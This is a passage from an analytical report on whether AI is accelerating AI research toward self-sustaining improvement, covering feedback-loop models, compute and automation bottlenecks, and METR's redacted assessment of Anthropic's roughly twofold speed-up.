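The rows with a lower $\lambda$ keep $r$ at 1.4, because long-run growth rates can be used to estimate the ratio $\lambda/\beta$ but are little help in estimating either exponent alone. If $\lambda$ fell to 1 and $\beta$ stayed at 1.01, $r$ would be just under 1 and there would be no acceleration. A year and a half is therefore near the fast end of what the equation gives, though a change that took 39 months would still be drastic. None of the rows allows for the bottlenecks discussed below.

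### The loop at today's level of automation

Full automation is hypothetical. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop already sustains itself with the present mixture of people and AI. METR (2026), the organisation where Cunningham works, decided not to use "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term at all and to concentrate on this question of strength. The test multiplies three quantities:

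$$r \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1.$$

Here $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ is how much capability responds to algorithmic efficiency, $\varepsilon_{R,C}$ is how much research effort responds to capability, and $r$ is how much efficiency responds to research effort. Together they determine how much further improvement an initial improvement in efficiency produces. If the further improvement is larger than the initial one, progress accelerates.

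Start with capability. The calibration assumes that doubling algorithmic efficiency helps a model as much as doubling its training compute, so each doubling is worth about 4.5 ECI points. (The corresponding elasticity is 6.5, with capability defined as the exponential of the index.)

When efficiency grows steadily, the return to research, $r$, equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency triples each year, based on a 2024 estimate of progress in the first stage of training. Staff at the leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year and chips about 3.3-fold, so research effort also roughly tripled, which makes $r$ equal to 1.

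If $r$ is 1, research effort has to double every time efficiency doubles, or the pace will drop. A doubling of efficiency is worth 4.5 points, so each point has to raise research effort by about 15 per cent. Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would pass the test if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15 per cent more productive.

The evidence is weakest on how much each point speeds up research. Studies from around February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, had not shown conclusively that AI sped up engineers at all. By April 2026, Anthropic's engineers were estimating a fourfold boost. That is a compound gain of 9 per cent per point over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8. At the threshold rate, the boost would have been roughly tenfold. Each doubling of efficiency has raised research effort by about half, but it would have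 to double research effort to reach the threshold.

The comparison between 9 and 15 per cent is uncertain in both directions. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate, in which efficiency across the whole training process grows tenfold a year. That would make $r$ 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7 per cent, which the loop would already have passed. Ho and Whitfill's highest central value for $r$, 1.9, would put the threshold at 8 per cent. But the 9 per cent is probably much too high, because it relies on engineers' own estimates of how much AI helps them as a measure of research output, which also depends on chips. The data are also loosely matched, since the survey of engineers accompanied a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. The loop does not seem to have passed the threshold yet, mainly because of these doubts about the engineers' fourfold estimate.

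An average over 16 points may also hide a recent rise. If the first eight points raised research effort by 40 per cent and the last eight supplied the rest of the fourfold gain, the recent rate would be 14 per cent per point, almost at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the response is increasing, and point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

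### Why another estimate is so much lower

In September 2026 Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction writer, argued that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, less than a doubling in strength would be enough.

Naam calls the calibration behind his number tentative, and he supports the number with evidence about what AI contributes to finished research. OpenAI's models needed human help on much shorter research tasks than coding benchmarks would suggest, reaching 80 per cent success only on tasks that take a person about 15 minutes. OpenAI's use of tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) rose 124-fold per researcher, but each researcher ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. Naam adds that training and thinking time both have steep diminishing returns, so keeping up the pace takes ever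 more resources.

The difference between the two estimates comes mostly from different assumptions about how much AI has helped. In Cunningham and colleagues' framework, a loop five to ten times too weak would mean that each ECI point adds only 1.5 to 3 per cent to research effort. Over 16 points, this multiplies effort by 1.3 to 1.6, not by four. Judging AI's contribution by the number of experiments gives a result in Naam's range, while accepting the engineers' estimates of time saved gives one near 9 per cent. Neither measure is good, because engineers can overestimate how much time they save, and a count of experiments misses any improvement in their quality and may be low because chips are scarce.

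Cunningham and colleagues describe another way to calculate the response, which can also produce a very low figure. Estimates by Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) imply that one more ECI point is worth about as much as 15 to 30 per cent more AI workers. How much this adds to total research effort depends on the share of its research budget that a laboratory spends on running those workers. If the share is a tenth, a point adds 1.5 to 3 per cent. To reach 15 per cent, the share would have to be at least a half. Laboratories don't publish this share, but it is rising fast. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the portion of its research compute used for internal coding work had grown a hundredfold in six months.

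### Experiments need chips

A laboratory with a million AI researchers and today's chips could have more ideas than it has the compute to test. This would matter less if extra thinking could replace extra experiments. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to find out whether it can in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using changes in the relative prices of labour and compute.

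Two versions of the analysis led to opposite conclusions. In the version that counted the total compute available for research, labour was a good substitute for compute, and a software-driven explosion was possible. In the version that measured research compute against the size of the largest training runs, the two inputs were complements, so more of one was of little use without more of the other, and a software-driven explosion was not possible. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

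In the pessimistic version, better algorithms don't let a laboratory run more experiments. Suppose a convincing test of an idea needs 1 per cent of the compute in a full training run. If the full run takes 100,000 chip-days and the laboratory has 10,000 chip-days a month for research, it can run ten tests a month. If algorithmic efficiency then doubles, a test of the old size needs half as much compute. But the full run is now twice as powerful on the same chips, and a convincing test still needs 1 per cent of it, or 1,000 chip-days. The laboratory can still run only ten tests a month, however many researchers it has.

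The outcome then depends on whether tests have to grow with the largest models. Chan and colleagues don't think anyone knows. Small tests may be a poor guide to what works at full size, but researchers already extrapolate successfully from very small ones, and further research could improve the method. AI could also choose better tests. In some situations, AI systems are already better than human experts at predicting which research ideas will work. If one test in ten used to succeed and better selection raised that to five in ten, the laboratory would make five times as many discoveries on the same chips. But the success rate can't rise above ten in ten, so better selection on its own would give a large one-off gain.

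An experiment could settle this dispute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories give different teams random amounts of labour and compute. That would be expensive, so they also propose asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### Tasks that resist automation

Under Amdahl's law, which comes from a 1967 result about parallel computing, the part of a job that can't be sped up limits how much faster the whole job can go. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies this law to work that people do with AI, treating the novel part of a task as the part that can't be sped up.

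The maximum speed-up rises as automation spreads, from tenfold when people do 10 per cent of the work to twentyfold at 5 per cent and a hundredfold at 1 per cent. Each halving of the human share doubles the limit, so a bottleneck ends the acceleration only if automation stalls. A laboratory can also change what it works on. Gustafson's law, a 1988 reply to Amdahl's law, is based on the observation that people with faster computers usually take on bigger problems. A laboratory whose coding takes almost no time might likewise choose projects that need a great deal of coding.

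*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, 2026) models mathematically how software and hardware research feed each other, and examines when the whole system accelerates. The two loops reinforce each other, much as Burtsev's connected laboratories do, so neither has to be strong enough alone. By Chan and colleagues' account of the result, sufficiently fast automation of both kinds of research could cause an explosion even if some tasks remain bottlenecks. The result concerns what is possible in principle, and because it relies on hardware, it is weaker support for an explosion through software alone.

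Evidence is missing on which tasks will stay difficult and how much those tasks matter. Test results so far are mixed. Cunningham and colleagues report that AI models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on optimisation problems, but often fail at complex debugging. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, still fails some of the company's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days. Later models may well learn to do this debugging. Knowing which question to ask next is more likely to remain a bottleneck, but researchers don't agree on how to measure that skill.

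### Long training runs

More researchers can't speed up a training run that has already started, and a full run takes three months or more. In the tenfold calculation, the first four doublings of efficiency take 4.5, 3.4, 2.6 and 2.0 months, and the ninth takes about two weeks. From the third doubling on, efficiency would have to double in less time than it now takes to train one model.

Laboratories could avoid some of the delay from training runs by repeatedly improving one model after its main training. Chan and colleagues note that more efficient training would also help, because a laboratory could reach a given capability with a shorter run. But laboratories have usually used such savings to train a more capable model, and competition would push them to do so again. There is no direct evidence of how much either method can reduce the delay.

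### How much a larger workforce helps

Once AI can do the work of an expert, the number of researchers could jump from the thousands that the leading companies employ to millions. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about $10^{13}$ tokens a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens on attempts of up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million researchers, with a plausible range from 2 million to 200 million, if expert-level systems cost no more to run than current ones.

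The research equation gives a result no one believes for a jump of this size. Going from 5,000 researchers to 20 million is a 4,000-fold increase, and with $\lambda = 1.40$ it would make progress about 110,000 times faster overnight. The tenfold calculation avoids this by starting from today's pace, which in effect ignores the jump. This is very cautious and may offset some of the optimism elsewhere.

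Economists have only checked such equations against growth of a few per cent a year. Chan and colleagues, citing Philip Trammell's *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D* (2026), warn that the equations may not hold for very large amounts of research labour. Some problems have to be solved in order, because the second question only makes sense once someone has answered the first. Larger groups are also harder to coordinate. A group of 10 has 45 pairs of people who might need to talk, and a group of 20 has 190.

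Naam goes further in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* He disputes the 2.6-fold gain from doubling the researchers, saying that experiments with teams of AI agents show much weaker returns. In the clearest results he finds, the returns are logarithmic or worse. With logarithmic returns, going from 10 agents to 100 helps as much as going from 100 to 1,000, so each further gain of the same size takes ten times as many agents. If every doubling of efficiency also needs a fixed percentage more research than the last, a feedback loop with such returns will fade.

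Naam's argument is strong where many copies of one model work on the same hard problem, since after a while they mostly repeat each other. But a laboratory works on many problems, and Naam says that independent jobs can scale in proportion to the number of workers. A lot of AI research consists of trying separate small changes to see which ones help. The experiments also keep the model fixed, whereas in the feedback loop the agents become more capable as well as more numerous.

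Both sides cite an example from mathematics. OpenAI reported that around 10,000 agents, working together for 88 hours, had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open questions in the subject. Naam replies that we can't infer from the number of agents how much the last 9,000 added. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Noahpinion quotes, thinks AI research resembles the kind of mathematics these systems are good at, where persistence uncovers many results that were already within reach. If he is right, large teams of agents could speed up AI research a great deal for a while, but it is unclear how much would be left to find after that.

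### Gains that appear only at scale

Some algorithms are better only in large models. The transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, greatly reduces the compute needed for large training runs but reduces it only modestly for small ones. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and six colleagues estimate that efficiency in the first stage of training has improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale.

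This matters because researchers don't measure algorithmic progress directly. They measure capability, subtract what extra compute should have contributed and credit algorithms with the rest. Cunningham and colleagues show how this can go wrong with an extreme case. Let capability be

$$C = \min(A, T) \times T,$$

where $T$ is training compute. If $A$ and $T$ are both 10, capability is 100. If both rise to 20, capability is 400. An economist who divides capability by compute finds that the result went from 10 to 20 and concludes that better algorithms doubled what each chip could do. Now the chips stop at 20 and AI researchers push $A$ to 40. Capability stays at 400. The algorithms got better, but their benefit depended on chips that never arrived.

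Nobody thinks the real relationship is this extreme, and progress at small scale shows that some gains don't need more hardware. A laboratory entering a software-driven explosion would also have today's very large stock of chips, so it would keep every improvement that already works at that size. It would lose ideas that only help in models larger than it can train, and that loss could still be substantial. If efficiency at a fixed scale initially grew 1.5-fold a year, the first doubling in the tenfold calculation would take more than 20 months, and the whole process about six and a half years.

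Scale dependence also makes the 15 per cent threshold less reliable, because the threshold assumes that doubling efficiency adds as many ECI points as doubling compute. If doubling efficiency adds fewer, each point has to contribute more to research for the loop to sustain itself.

### Growth spurts

AI will almost certainly help with some parts of model-building more than others. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to produce *growth spurts*, which end when the parts AI doesn't help with become the bottleneck.

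Suppose a training job takes 100 chip-days, 90 of them in routines that AI can improve and 10 in work that it can't. Suppose also that the efficiency of those routines doubles repeatedly, on the accelerating schedule for an $r$ of 1.5. This assumption is generous, because slower improvement in the job as a whole would also slow the growth of the AI workforce.

| Doubling | Months it takes | Chip-days for the whole job afterwards | Growth in overall efficiency per month |
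|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 6.0 | 55.0 | 10.5% |
| 2nd | 4.8 | 32.5 | 11.7% |
| 3rd | 3.8 | 21.3 | 11.9% |
| 4th | 3.0 | 15.6 | 10.8% |
| 5th | 2.4 | 12.8 | 8.7% |
| 6th | 1.9 | 11.4 | 6.3% |

Overall progress accelerates for more than a year, then slows, even though the part that AI works on is improving faster than ever. Someone measuring the loop in the first year would correctly find that it was self-sustaining during that year. Unless AI learns to improve the rest of the job, the job will always take at least 10 chip-days, which limits the total gain to tenfold.

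A spurt ends in the same way if the part that AI can improve has little room for improvement. It can also end because an agent quickly collects the easy gains in a piece of code and then gets very little from further attempts. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check. Researchers can tell within minutes whether a change makes a model run faster, but they may need a large training run to tell whether a new network design is better. The early gains would then mostly be reductions in running costs, and the pace of progress would increasingly depend on the slower work on new designs.

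The spurt might also be limited to narrow abilities. AI could become much better at optimising code and scoring well on research benchmarks without improving as quickly at work that is hard to check. Algorithmic efficiency would then improve faster, while most of the economy would change little. But a system built only to raise benchmark scores could still find a method for learning from far fewer examples, which would help in almost every field.

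In *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert forecasts a year or more of rapid progress as AI takes over difficult engineering, but he doesn't think it will lead to a fast takeoff. A spurt like this and the start of an intelligence explosion would look the same in total efficiency figures for quite some time. To tell them apart, outsiders would need to know which components are improving and what share of the cost the other components make up, and laboratories could report both.

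## How much AI has sped up AI research so far

In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic let outsiders at METR examine figures of this kind. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Readers cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

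### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team amounted to about two and a half full-time people. METR's summary, reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says they saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute in each area, past improvements in algorithmic efficiency, headcount, spending on AI agents and internal surveys. They also interviewed about 15 people.

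Anthropic held back a few items as too sensitive. Midway through, it also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety. METR took no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

METR had thought a marked acceleration was unlikely because of diminishing returns and the dependence on compute. Most of the staff on the project now accept the doubling, although they still disagree about the evidence. Their change of mind is some evidence for the doubling, since they weren't looking to confirm what they already believed.

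### A steeper line since October 2025

The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to hugobowne's online notes *Epoch AI*, Anthropic took Epoch's statistical method and added hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Because the internal and public data overlap so little, scores on the two indices aren't directly comparable. Benjamin Todd's best guess, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and other multi-step tasks, while mathematics has more influence on the top end of Epoch's.

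Since October 2025, AECI scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that rate, the index rises about as much in one year as it used to in two.

The interval doesn't cover every choice METR made in its analysis. Ben Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, though most versions came out near two. After also considering the redacted evidence, METR puts its overall estimate at about two, but would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

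The result depends partly on three unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training them between July and October 2026. Mowshowitz concedes that with only the released models, one could argue that the pace jumped once, at Claude Mythos, and did not otherwise change.

The philosopher Toby Ord makes a related objection, which the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, calls the strongest she has seen. Mythos came from a much bigger training run than its predecessors, and a bigger run usually brings a one-off gain. Suppose the index rose by 19 points in a year instead of the usual 10, and 5 of the 19 came from the jump in size. The underlying pace would then be 14 points a year, or 1.4 times the old one, which is Ord's figure. The distinction matters for forecasts because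 a one-off gain adds nothing to next year's progress. A reader's comment on the LessWrong post *Over eight months of progress in two* supports this view, saying that Claude Opus 4.7, a smaller model that followed Mythos Preview, stayed on the old trend.

Rodriguez passes on a reply from the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who says the test scores are just the part of METR's evidence that Anthropic left unredacted, and not the main reason for METR's conclusion. If he is right, Ord's objection weakens only the public evidence, and outsiders can't tell how strong the redacted evidence is.

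METR's estimate of the acceleration also fell to 1.4, by a different route from Ord's, when it included models from all developers, not just Anthropic's. METR suggests that the index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, so that some of the apparent acceleration is catching up, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tested METR's finding with public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but the results convinced him.

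### Why METR credits AI

METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute, the obvious alternative explanation. Anthropic's compute kept growing, but growth at the old rate can't by itself explain a faster pace.

A better way to train models can speed up progress without AI doing any of the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds an earlier acceleration in three of four measures of progress, apparently because people had learned to train reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in the late 2025 acceleration too. Rodriguez says hiring, new data and research breakthroughs might have started that acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted.

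METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the *current acceleration*, not 80 per cent of the progress. If Anthropic is moving at twice its old pace, AI adds 80 per cent of the old pace, and without AI the company would still be moving at 1.2 times that pace. If the true speed-up is only 1.3 times, the same share adds about a quarter of the old pace.

Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80 per cent figure. The remaining evidence includes interviews in which researchers describe trying many more ideas because Claude can test them quickly. Rodriguez also points out that the index turned upwards at about the time Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. But this timing is weak evidence if other causes produced much of the upturn in late 2025, as METR believes. The better argument is that the faster pace has continued for a year while AI's role has grown.

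Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates how much AI would have to help researchers for overall AI progress to become twice as fast. (She works at METR but took no part in the assessment.) If training compute keeps growing at the same rate, and compute and better algorithms each supplied half of past progress, algorithmic progress would have to become three times as fast. If algorithms supplied two-thirds, it would have to become 2.5 times as fast.

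In a simple model that gives equal weight to researchers' labour and compute for experiments, tripling algorithmic progress through labour alone takes nine times as much labour. Cotra allows for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it, and gets a range of four to nine times as much. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she guesses that AI now multiplies researchers' labour by about ten.

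That number is sensitive to the weights. If labour counted for two-thirds instead of half, tripling algorithmic progress would take about five times the labour, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. If it seems implausible that Anthropic's researchers get ten days' work done in a day, that is a reason to doubt the doubling, or AI's share in it.

### What readers can't check

METR's full report is about 100 pages long. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the public version, and METR could disclose only that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the missing information. The redactions cover important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

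Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is a serious one for anyone who worries about an intelligence explosion, but withholding such details also means the public knows least about the facts that would settle how dangerous the situation is.

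Publishing the redacted evidence might not have produced agreement. METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it.

METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, data, training compute or compute for experiments would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. This finding bears directly on the dispute about whether a laboratory with plenty of AI labour would run short of chips for experiments, but economists can't use it to improve their estimates because the underlying numbers are redacted. METR also isn't confident in the finding, since its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information.

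Another limitation is that the index consists mostly of tasks with answers that a program can check, and success at those can overstate how useful a model is. An earlier study listed in METR's *Notes* found that maintainers of software projects would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark. A constant gap between scores and usefulness wouldn't distort the *growth* in scores, but that growth would be distorted if laboratories had become better at training for checkable tasks than for everything else.

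The index could also understate progress. Rodriguez cites METR's observation that AI's scores in mathematics haven't accelerated much, even though AI systems have started to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, meaning the best models already get nearly everything right and have little room to show improvement.

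The baseline is uncertain too. METR says Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If a normal pace would have been 12 points a year instead of 10, a rise of 19 points is a speed-up of about 1.6 times. But METR also lists signs that some growth rates have recently risen further, which a full-year average would partly hide.

### Anthropic's own estimates

Anthropic has a rule that depends on whether the speed-up is above two. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it takes as its models become more capable, includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration. As Cotra summarises the version of July 2026, Anthropic reaches the threshold when two conditions hold:

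- It observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research.
- The increase is plausibly due to AI automating research, not to compute or other inputs.

By that point, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development closely.

Anthropic said in its public risk report of August 2026 that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite. According to Markus Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the overall speedup could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97 times.

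The estimate is too uncertain for the difference between 1.97 and 2 to matter, so "Not yet by a factor of 2" was a misleading summary, even if it was literally true of the central estimate. METR judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

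Anthropic's system cards, the technical documents that accompany its models, give lower figures for the speed-up than METR's 1.9. In September, the card for Claude Opus 5.5 put it at 1.5 or more, which is compatible with METR's figure. The card for Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, put it at 1.7. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR explains the gap between 1.7 and 1.9 by saying that its own analysis included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. The three numbers don't by themselves show that progress sped up between September and November.

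In the week of METR's report, Anthropic said in its stock market listing documents that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic says in its latest filing that it has crossed the threshold, based on the current pace and what it expects from its next models. When she wrote, Anthropic had said only that it was evaluating the implications. McCandlish had promised that the company would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", covering the pace of progress, where the company stands against its policy, and new safety and security measures. A detailed account of how Anthropic reached its new conclusion would be more useful than the announcement, because the rule lets it count progress that it expects but has not yet made.

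### What staff say about their own productivity

The largest estimates come from Anthropic's employees. In informal Slack polls in October, they estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 was about half that.

METR treats these answers as very weak evidence. People put little effort into them, and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company as much. An engineer who finishes a program in an hour instead of a day may still have to wait a week for the experiment that uses it.

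People are also bad at judging how much time AI saves them. In a randomised trial that METR published in 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19 per cent longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI tools, but afterwards they believed the tools had made them about 20 per cent faster. AI has improved a great deal since then, so the trial cannot be used to estimate its effect today, but it is still a good reason to distrust self-reports.

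Anthropic's surveys had drawn criticism before. In a review published in May, METR (2026) found that a staff survey in the company's February risk report provided little evidence about the level of risk. METR objected to the small sample, the framing and the coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. Anthropic had used that survey to argue that risk was *low*, so the problem isn't simply that surveys exaggerate. After Anthropic published the fourfold estimate for Mythos Preview, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked the company to disclose the wording of the question and how long people spent answering.

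Records of finished work don't depend on memory, but they can overstate gains in productivity. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. When code takes less effort to write, people also write programs they wouldn't have bothered with before. Thomas Kwa of METR nevertheless argues that, under standard economic assumptions, an eightfold increase implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled what individual researchers get done.

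Kwa's figure is a minimum, and on its own it is too small to explain METR's result. In Cotra's simple model, doubling labour multiplies algorithmic progress by about 1.4. If algorithms account for half of all progress, the total pace rises by only a fifth. Either AI helps researchers far more than Kwa's minimum, or labour matters more than Cotra assumes, or AI has sped up Anthropic less than METR thinks. We can't tell which from the employees' twelvefold estimate, even though it happens to be close to Cotra's ten.

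### Work that AI "leads"

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. Claude leads a piece of work when it does the work from start to finish under human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so any mistakes they made about what counts as leading would affect the figure.

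AI's share of the work does not measure how much faster research goes. If AI did 26 per cent of a fixed amount of work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. Doubling the speed would require AI to speed up much of the other 74 per cent too. This is consistent with what Anthropic's employees told METR, which is that AI still speeds up research mostly by assisting people and less through fully autonomous work. The share can also rise without AI replacing any human work, if Claude leads many small projects that nobody would otherwise have started.

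In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and set the research priorities. OpenAI's claim is about the length and type of task its AI can handle, whereas Anthropic's is about how much of the company's actual work AI handles, so comparing the two doesn't show which company is ahead.

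The word "intern" also suggests more independence than the results support. Help Net Security reported in September that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. OpenAI's figures so far describe a tool that can save a great deal of time with competent supervision. Its next target, for March 2028, is an automated AI researcher.

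### When AI works without a researcher

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested how AI agents do research with much less human direction. They used a *shadow evaluation*, in which agents try to answer the research question of a real project that hasn't been published yet. The agents can't have learned the answer from the internet, and the original researchers can judge the result.

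Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked for six days on the questions behind two unpublished papers. They did all the engineering themselves, but the original authors rejected both results. A repeat of one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

Two papers are a tiny sample, and authors may be especially critical of work on their own subject. Anthropic's best internal models in October were also newer than those tested. Still, this test is closer to real research than most benchmarks, because the agents had to decide what to try and what their results meant. The results suggest that writing and running the code is no longer the hard part, and that AI still lacks much of the judgement needed to turn experiments into a sound paper.

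None of this contradicts METR's doubling, because an AI system that can do all the engineering but can't produce an acceptable paper could still speed up a researcher who supplies the judgement. METR similarly found that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself, though Anthropic's researchers described early signs that this may change. The shadow evaluation is evidence against the stronger claim that AI could already carry on the research without people.

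Another way to look for acceleration is to count what research produces. *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* (August 2026), by Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR, examines public records of discoveries in cyber security, mathematics and algorithms over time. Such counts don't depend on a laboratory's choice of benchmarks or on people's opinions of their own productivity. But some of these fields are more relevant to AI research than others. A model can find more security flaws by searching more code, without helping to build the next model. Algorithms are more relevant, but leading laboratories keep their best ones secret, so research at Anthropic could double in speed without changing the public record.

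### From a faster pace to a self-sustaining loop

Suppose that METR is right about everything, including the 80 per cent. The loop might still be too weak to sustain itself.

The research equation shows why. If $\lambda$ and $r$ are both 1, and more staff and chips triple research effort every year, algorithmic efficiency also triples every year. If AI then doubles research effort once and doesn't improve after that, algorithmic progress immediately becomes twice as fast. But faster research also uses up ideas faster, so the pace falls to 1.4 times the old one after six months, 1.2 times after a year and 1.06 times after two years. A measurement taken in the first weeks would correctly show a doubling, but the doubling wouldn't last.

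In this example, the pace stays doubled only if AI's contribution keeps growing, from doubling research effort at the start to multiplying it sixfold a year later. So the persistence of Anthropic's acceleration is more informative than its size. If AI is the main cause, its help has probably increased a lot over the year.

Even that wouldn't show self-sustaining acceleration, because Anthropic's compute kept growing throughout the year. METR ruled out *faster* growth in training compute as the cause, but didn't show that progress would have accelerated on a fixed stock of chips. Some of AI's growing contribution may have come from running more agents on more hardware. Progress at a steady two times the old pace would be remarkable, but it would be faster exponential growth rather than an explosion.

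METR's finding also covers only how fast the index rises, not how much each extra point adds to research, which is what the calibrated threshold concerns. Several researchers shortened their forecasts after reading the report. They may be right to, but they can't tell from the doubling alone which side of the threshold Anthropic is on.

More data like this would help a little. If the speed-up rose from twofold to threefold and then fourfold over successive half-years, while compute grew as before, it would be very hard to argue that the loop is fading. But the interval is wide, from 1.5 to 2.8, so a modest rise or fall could go unnoticed for several more models.

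Other measurements would track the feedback more directly. Anthropic could report its gains in algorithmic efficiency at a fixed training size, which would exclude one-off jumps like the one Ord suspects at Mythos. It could also report how much compute it spends on running agents, so outsiders could separate the benefit of better models from the benefit of more copies. METR saw records of algorithmic efficiency and agent spending during its eleven weeks, so both kinds of data exist in some form. The most useful evidence would require a new experiment. When a better model is ready, Anthropic could give it to some research teams at random, leave the others with the old one for a few months, and compare how much progress each group makes on the same compute budget.

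## What would make the world unrecognisable

Even if Anthropic has doubled its pace of research, the world is still easy to recognise. Faster AI research changes life outside the laboratory only when its results affect the economy, public institutions or the balance of power. The world would be unrecognisable if these had changed so much, and so quickly, that present experience was a poor guide to it. This definition needs criteria that someone could check for how much change is enough.

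### Four criteria

Economic growth is the easiest such change to measure. Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) defines explosive growth as world output rising by more than 30 per cent a year. Cotra, then his colleague at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, called AI "transformative" if it raised annual growth to 20 to 30 per cent, roughly ten times the present rate. Output rises by about a third in a decade at 3 per cent a year, and nearly fourteenfold at 30 per cent.

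National accounts would show such growth, with some delay. One year of it wouldn't be enough evidence, because economies can also grow quickly while recovering from a war or a deep recession. Output figures also miss much of what people get cheaply or free. Cunningham and colleagues cite experiments in which people valued their chatbots at far more than the companies earn from them. Some drastic changes would barely register as growth, since a coup might leave output unchanged and a catastrophe would reduce it.

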